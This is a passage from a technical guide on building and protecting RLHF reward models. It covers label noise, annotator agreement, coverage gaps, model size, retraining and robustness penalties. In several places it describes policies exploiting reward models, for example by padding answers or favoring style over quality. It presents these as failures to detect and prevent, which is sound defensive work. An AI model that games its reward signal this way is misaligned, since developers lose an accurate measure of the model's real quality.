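Size is also a poor proxy for accuracy, because Coste and colleagues' largest reward model still learned from data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. When they removed the label errors instead, the benefit of an ensemble did shrink, from about 75% to about 30% in best-of-N. With noisy labels, the ensemble members also disagreed with each other much more from the start of PPO, which suggests that the ensemble had more error specific to each member to reduce.

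Together, the experiments suggest that a robustness method helps less when the reward model makes fewer of the errors that the method can correct. A larger reward model that still makes those errors may need just as much protection. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles showed both patterns, as their benefit shrank in RLHF on dialogue but held steady in best-of-N on summaries.

Coste and colleagues had no highly accurate reward models, so their results provide little evidence about such models. Among the studies that included more accurate ones, the benefit was close to zero for Qwen 1.5B in Ono and colleagues' data sweep and slightly negative in several of Huang and colleagues' comparisons with ArmoRM.

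### The best strength for an unreliable reward model

At the other extreme, a reward model can be so unreliable on a task that the best strength gives it little weight. *From Curiosity to Caution* varied the weight on its penalty for unfamiliar responses from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. On grade-school math problems with N = 512, accuracy was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 72.5% at 0.2, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. Combining the two with a strong penalty therefore gave higher accuracy than using either alone.

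The same reward model did much worse on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. At N = 512, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the reward model and the penalty combined, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. On MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, the figures were 8.5%, 10.1% and 11.9%. In both cases, adding the reward model's scores to the penalty made the selection worse.

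A single strength is therefore unlikely to suit every task a policy has to learn. A developer who tunes it on a mix of easy and hard prompts may settle on a value that is too high for some and too low for others. If accuracy in the pilot run varies widely between tasks, it is worth tuning the strength separately for each one.

### Tuning the strength without a gold reward model

The experiments above used gold scores or known answers to judge the strengths. A developer can use fresh human labels instead, with a few precautions:

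1. Choose a KL coefficient that prevents collapse, and keep it the same in every run. Pick about four strengths that span a wide range, and add a run with a strength of zero. For SignCert-PO, shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would be a reasonable start. With Pythia 1B and 116,000 pairs, 10% had no benefit and 40% tripled the win rate, so a narrow sweep could miss the useful range.
2. Train a policy at each strength from the same starting point, and save checkpoints at several values of KL divergence. For best-of-N, use the same sampled responses and the same N for every strength.
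3. Compare each protected policy with the unprotected one at equal KL divergence. After the same number of steps, a protected policy may look better only because it has moved less, which early stopping or a larger β could achieve more cheaply. An advantage at equal KL shows that the method improved the direction of training.
4. Have people choose between the two policies' responses to the same prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% is just large enough to take seriously.
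5. Compare the most promising strength with zero again on new prompts. If four strengths all had no effect, the best of the four would still win about 52.6% of its comparisons on average with 400 labels each. Choosing the highest result and reporting it would be another case of the optimizer's curse.
6. Compare the two policies once more, this time using the best checkpoint from each run. A protected policy might be no better at a given KL divergence but able to move further before its quality falls. Use separate labels for choosing the checkpoints and for the final comparison.

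If no strength is clearly better than zero, the developer should turn the method off. If several strengths do equally well and the reward model is likely to improve, the weakest is the safer choice, because a weaker penalty will do less damage if nobody adjusts it when the reward model improves.

Developers need to repeat the sweep whenever the reward model changes, even if only the scale of its scores changes. If the scores double, a penalty of λ times the variance quadruples, so it becomes twice as strong relative to the scores even though the ranking of responses is the same. A smaller sweep with zero, half and all of the current strength is usually enough to show whether the old setting has become too strong. If zero or half does better, the developer can test lower values before starting the next full training run.

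## Deciding whether to build a more accurate reward model

Tuning a robustness method with the sweep in Section 6 takes 2,000 labels and five training runs. A developer could use those labels to improve the reward model instead. Whether that works better depends on where the reward model's mistakes come from, because new data corrects only some kinds of mistakes.

### How often annotators agree

Yan and colleagues had two groups label the same 209 pairs of responses. One group was in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. Each group could choose either response or call a tie, and their labels matched 70% of the time.

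This figure understates the quality of the labels. The groups chose opposite winners for only 4.5% of the pairs, so in most mismatches one group chose a winner and the other called it a tie. Among pairs with a clear preference, the labels matched 77% of the time and contradicted each other 6.5% of the time. So when both groups chose a winner, they chose the same one about 92% of the time.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, and its labels matched those of the trained annotators on 64% of them. They treat this as a drop from 70%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because they picked the 85 pairs mainly from cases where the two human groups had disagreed. GPT-4's labels matched those of the outside annotators on only 44% of the same pairs. Its closer match with the trained annotators on these mostly contested pairs is a point in its favor.

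*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 63% agreement between annotators on the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. It also reports substantial disagreement in a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, even after careful filtering and among annotators who follow the same rubric.

### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose a share f of the test labels is wrong at random. A reward model then matches a label either by being right about a correctly labeled pair or by being wrong about a mislabeled one, so

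measured accuracy = f + (1 − 2f) × true accuracy

| True accuracy | 8% wrong labels | 18% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| 90% | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 80% | 75% | 69% | 62% |
| 70% | 67% | 63% | 58% |

If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 70%, and halving a reward model's errors from 20% to 10% raises its measured accuracy by only 4 points. For that improvement to be twice its standard error, each reward model must be tested on about 1,150 labeled pairs, compared with 100 if the labels were perfect. A developer who tests on a few hundred pairs could easily discard a much better reward model because it seemed no better than the old one.

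Agreement between two annotators is not the same as the share of correct labels. If one of them is always right, 70% agreement means that the other is wrong 30% of the time. If both make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

In that case, 70% agreement means that each annotator is wrong about 18% of the time, and 63% agreement means about 25%. A perfect reward model would match about 75% of the labels in a dataset with 63% agreement, so a reward model can score well above the annotators' agreement rate.

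### Noise that averages out and bias that doesn't

Random labeling mistakes slow a reward model's learning but don't reverse the preferences it learns. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 30% of the labels get flipped. A still wins 66% of the comparisons, so with enough data the reward model will learn to rank A higher. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, so a policy trained with the same β would move less towards A.

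Asking several people about the same pair also helps. If each label is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent labels is right 84% of the time.

When annotators share a bias, collecting more labels makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. Suppose annotators compare a fluent false answer with an honest admission of ignorance, and 60% of them choose the false one. A majority vote of five annotators will be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. Correcting this requires better labels, such as those from annotators who know the subject, have time to check sources, or can run the code.

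Some disagreement reflects real differences in what users want, rather than noise or bias. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, rating the blunt answer 1 and the gentle one 0.9. The other 40% are offended by the blunt answer, and rate it 0 and the gentle one 1. The blunt answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, even though its average rating is 0.6 and the gentle answer's is 0.94. Comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how strongly, so a larger sample from the same population would give the same result.

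Diffusion reward models keep more of this information by producing a distribution of scores for each response. For the blunt answer, the distribution could have one peak for each group of users. Wang and colleagues report that the distributions had more distinct peaks when annotators disagreed more, and that policies trained with these reward models improved. A developer still has to decide whether to maximize the average score or avoid answers that some users hate.

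### Coverage

A reward model can have serious errors even when its training labels are perfect. Yan and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment with eight numbered prompts and eight numbered responses, where the best response to each prompt had the same number as the prompt. For each prompt, an ideal annotator compared the best response with two others picked at random and always chose correctly. The reward model trained on these comparisons was still far from correct, and so was the policy trained with it.

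The data covered at most 16 of the 56 possible comparisons between a best response and a worse one. For each prompt, at least five of the seven wrong responses never appeared, so a neural network's scores for them depend on what it learned from the rest of the data. For example, if it learns that response 3 wins on prompt 3, and the data for prompt 5 doesn't include response 3, it may wrongly score response 3 highly on prompt 5 too.

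Yan and colleagues conclude that obtaining an optimal reward model is nearly impossible even with a perfect annotator. This overstates the difficulty for the toy problem, where the 40 missing comparisons would identify every best response. Their conclusion is more convincing for real language, where nobody can label more than a tiny fraction of possible responses.

In this experiment, Yan and colleagues trained three more reward models with different random seeds and gave the ordinary score a weight of w = 0.4 and the worst case a weight of 0.6. The policy then learned the right answer to every prompt without any new labels. Ensembles handle this kind of error best because reward models with different seeds often fill gaps in the data differently.

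Another remedy is to use the reward model only where its data is good. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models with RLHF and then with verifiable rewards. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or made it collapse, so Nvidia used only prompts from that data. It also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check the answers more reliably. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was 2% lower. Restricting the prompts requires no new labels, but it doesn't help if users will ask about the topics the developer left out.

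### Larger reward models

Wang and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes from Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The larger reward models scored higher on the original RewardBench, which tests pairwise accuracy. The last column shows scores on the benchmark's difficult conversation pairs.

| Parameters | Overall accuracy | Difficult conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% | 87.7% |
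| 32 billion | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| 72 billion | 95.2% | 89.7% |

The largest reward model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest, although the overall difference was only 3 points. The smaller models' scores also depended more on style and less on overall quality.

This mattered when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train 7-billion-parameter policies. They scored each policy on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, with and without a correction for style. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the highest corrected score. With the smallest reward model, the uncorrected score was much higher than the corrected one, and the reward rose largely because the policy wrote longer answers. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

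The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest, although the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics. Their scores on coding tests differed by less than 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that RLHF helps reasoning by reducing repetition and verbosity, which leaves more of the length limit for useful work.

They also tested three ways of stabilizing training. One was a weak KL penalty with β = 0.001. Another was to average the training loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses don't count for more. The last was to bound the rewards with

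tanh((score − average score for the prompt) / standard deviation for the prompt)

With this formula, a score three standard deviations above average counts 1.3 times as much as a score one standard deviation above, instead of three times as much.

| Reward model | Stabilizers | Training step of the best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
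| 7 billion | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty and averaging by response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7 billion | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72 billion | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72 billion | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

The stabilizers let training with the small reward model continue almost three times as long, but they didn't improve the reward model's judgments. Adding bounded rewards raised the uncorrected ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-corrected score by 0.8, so the extra gain seems to have come from style. With the large reward model, training worked slightly better without any of the three stabilizers. The two groups of runs started from different policies, so although the large reward model did well without stabilizers, the table doesn't show how the small one would have done with the same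 starting policy.

Scoring each response with a 72-billion-parameter reward model takes roughly ten times as much computation as with a 7-billion-parameter one. The extra computation recurs throughout training, although the developer doesn't have to collect new labels.

Making a reward model larger doesn't reliably make it more accurate on personal preferences. Ma and colleagues tested three InternLM2 reward models on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Accuracy rose from 59.0% with 1.8 billion parameters to 71.7% with 7 billion, then fell to 67.3% with 20 billion. A larger model can score an answer's general quality more accurately without having any more information about what a particular user wants.

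### What the leading reward models did with data

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the original RewardBench as close to saturation, which leaves little room to measure further progress. The paper also notes that GPT-4o and leading reward models reached only about 64% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize correct answers to difficult math, coding and reasoning problems.

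RewardBench 2 is also harder. The next table gives some of the best results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025.

| Reward model | Average | Safety | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 |
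| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 69.9 |

Newer reward models may have exceeded these scores, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which records results for 188 models, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

INF-ORM scored 95.0 on the original RewardBench, 18.5 points higher than its score here. Part of the difference arises because the right answer must now outscore three wrong answers instead of one. Under the normal model in Section 2, that change alone would lower 95% to about 88%. The rest is presumably because the questions are harder and the test prompts are better hidden.

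An 8-billion-parameter model had the highest score in the table, above several models with about nine times as many parameters. The older Skywork model of the same size scored 11 points lower, so size can't explain the improvement.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes the data used to train several earlier leading reward models. The second version of Skywork's original dataset had only 80,000 pairs, after the developers removed 4,957 that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. INF-ORM's developers used data derived from the same set, but had GPT-4o estimate how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one and gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference. InternLM2's developers used more than 2.4 million pairs, some with human labels and some synthetic. Models trained on the smaller datasets led the original RewardBench, which suggests that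 selecting good comparisons can matter more than collecting many.

Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models to compare preference datasets. Skywork's data helped most with safety and staying on topic, while Tulu's data helped with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave a higher average score than either dataset alone for every base model they tried. For mathematics, the base model mattered more than the preference data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is strong at mathematics, outperformed 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama and Tulu.

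A developer can therefore improve a reward model somewhat without collecting labels, by combining public datasets and choosing a base model that is good at the task. The number of passes through the data is also worth testing, because eight of Malik and colleagues' 18 best reward models trained for two passes, but Wang and colleagues got their best results with one.

### Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

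A reward model can lose much of its accuracy during training, as happened with the unprotected Pythia policy in Section 6.

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels between rounds of training. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has people label them, and retrains the reward model on both the old and new comparisons. If the developer dropped the old comparisons, the policy could return to mistakes that the reward model had learned to recognize.

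Most of the benefit comes from the first few rounds. According to the formula from Gao and colleagues in Section 3, k rounds raise the final gold score in proportion to log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The iterated simulation in Section 1 leveled off similarly. People must label new data in each round, which delays training.

Ackermann and colleagues (2025) use importance weighting to retrain a reward model without new labels. A response gets a weight of 3 if the current policy is three times as likely to give it as the policy that generated the data. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, so comparisons that resemble the policy's current behavior count more in training.

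Importance weighting leaves fewer useful comparisons as the policy moves away. Let C be Section 3's coverage coefficient, with the current policy as the target. The average squared weight of a pair of independently sampled responses is C², so M comparisons carry about as much information as

M / C²

equally weighted ones. For a policy that behaves like best-of-16 sampling, C is 8.3, and 100,000 comparisons are worth about 1,500. At C = 100, they are worth 10. Importance weighting is therefore useful for small changes in the policy, but after large ones, or when the policy produces responses that the data doesn't contain at all, the developer needs new labels. Retraining during policy training can still make a large difference, as it did for the Pythia policy in Section 6.

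### Using the policy's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, which updates the reward model after every training step. They found that the policy's hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a response, correlate with human preferences. R2M makes these numbers available to the reward model:

1. The policy generates several responses to each prompt and saves the hidden states from its last layer.
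2. A small added module combines these states with the reward model's own features, and the reward model scores the responses.
3. The policy trains on the scores.
4. R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new preference pair, and uses these pairs to update the added module and the reward model's final layer.

The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which saves time and memory compared with full retraining. Huang and colleagues describe the overhead relative to ordinary RLHF as minimal.

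Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in the RewardBench 2 table, was only 72.3% accurate on test comparisons from UltraFeedback. Adding the new module untrained lowered accuracy to 68.3% with a Qwen policy and 69.2% with a Llama policy. Training the module raised accuracy to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively.

With RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO, R2M also raised the Llama policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise made the Llama policy do worse than with ordinary RLOO, so the states seem to carry useful information.

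The weakness of this approach is that the reward model is trained on its own labels. If it scores a false but flattering response highest, the update strengthens that preference. Huang and colleagues tested a version that updates only the final layer on the reward model's own rankings, without hidden states. It raised the Llama policy's win rate to 31.0% but lowered the Pythia policy's from 75.3% to 66.9%. Another part of the training loss favors making one response stand out from the others, which could magnify the same kind of error.

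The accuracy test also used responses from UltraFeedback rather than from the trained policy, so it shows that the reward model improved, but not that it stayed accurate as training changed the policy's responses. A developer who tries R2M should check the reward model's on-policy accuracy against fresh human labels.

### Training reward models to ignore shortcuts

New data helps more if it contradicts the reward model's systematic errors. In adversarial training, the developer searches for responses that the reward model overrates, has people label them, and adds them to the training data. Causal methods try to teach the reward model which features actually make an answer better. For example, the developer can pad an answer with repetition and train the reward model to give both versions the same score, so that it learns not to reward length alone.

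Nemotron-Cascade's data included pairs with a similar purpose. Wang and colleagues had a language model change each prompt slightly and asked a strong model to answer the altered version. They used the strong model's fluent but off-topic answer as the rejected response and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt as the preferred one. A reward model can't rank such a pair correctly by favoring the more polished answer. Asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers did not work. Their published comparisons don't isolate how much these pairs helped.

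Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Suppose a reward model correctly judges 70% of pairs by their content and picks the longer answer in the rest. If the longer answer is better in 65% of those remaining pairs, the model's accuracy is 89.5%. An otherwise identical model that ignores length and guesses at random in those pairs reaches 85%. But once the policy has learned to pad its answers, the longer answer might be better in only 30% of those pairs. The first model's accuracy then falls to 79%, while the second's stays at 85%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on the original test data would pick the first model, even though it is less accurate on the padded answers.

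Other changes that improve robustness don't necessarily reduce accuracy. The five-headed reward model that Yan and colleagues used to estimate uncertainty was 75.6% accurate on their test comparisons, versus 74.5% for an ordinary one. It did better on general questions, writing, comprehension and mathematics. This doesn't show that adversarial or causal training also preserves accuracy, because neither reward model had learned to ignore a shortcut that worked on the test data.

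### Comparing new labels with more protection

The labels from the pilot run can show whether a more accurate reward model or a robustness method is likely to help more. The most useful labels are those on high-scoring responses, because optimization does harm by favoring responses that the reward model scores too highly.

1. Divide the prompts that have these labels into a training group and a test group. Retrain the reward model with half of the labels in the training group, then with all of them.
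2. For each test prompt, sample 16 new responses from a late checkpoint. Record which response each retrained reward model ranks highest, which one the original ranks highest, and which one the original would choose with protection.
3. Have people compare the original reward model's choice with each of the others. If two choices are the same response, count it as a tie without asking anyone.
4. Estimate the value of more labels from the difference between using half and using all. Since Section 3 suggests slow growth, assume that each further doubling adds no more than the last one did.
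5. Compare the expected gains with their full costs, including the labels and training runs needed to tune the protection.

Suppose the reward model's choices win 53% of the time after retraining on 400 labels and 56% after 800, while protection gives a 54% win rate. Another 800 labels might raise the reward model's win rate to about 59%, so buying them looks better than tuning the protection. If the win rate had instead been 55.5% after 400 labels and 56% after 800, another 800 would add perhaps half a point, and tuning the protection would be the better next step.

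A 3-point difference needs about 1,100 comparisons to reach twice its standard error, so a small test gives the developer little evidence about a difference of that size. For a method that only affects training, such as SignCert-PO, the developer has to get the win rates from the sweep in Section 6 instead.

The argument for improving accuracy first is that better labels can correct errors that show no warning sign. A more accurate reward model also lets the policy keep good but unusual answers, which robustness methods tend to suppress. In Section 6's preference-data sweep, five times as much data helped the Pythia policy slightly more than SignCert-PO did with the original data. But the 464,000 additional labels came from a gold reward model, and people would have taken far longer to produce them.

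One reason to try robustness methods before collecting more labels is that a KL penalty or an earlier stopping point takes little effort to try, while a round of labeling can take weeks. Robustness methods also make sense when annotators disagree about what a good answer is, since more of their labels won't settle the question. And they limit the damage from rare errors that a few thousand labels would probably miss.

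In most projects, developers can reasonably start with a light KL penalty, collect the first labels on high-scoring responses, and add stronger protection only if the comparison favors it. Most of the budget should go to accuracy if the low-disagreement errors from Section 5 are common or if each new batch of labels still improves the reward model's choices. If a single bad answer could do serious harm, developers should instead start with strong protection, keep it in place while collecting labels, and relax it only after people have checked the responses it was holding back.
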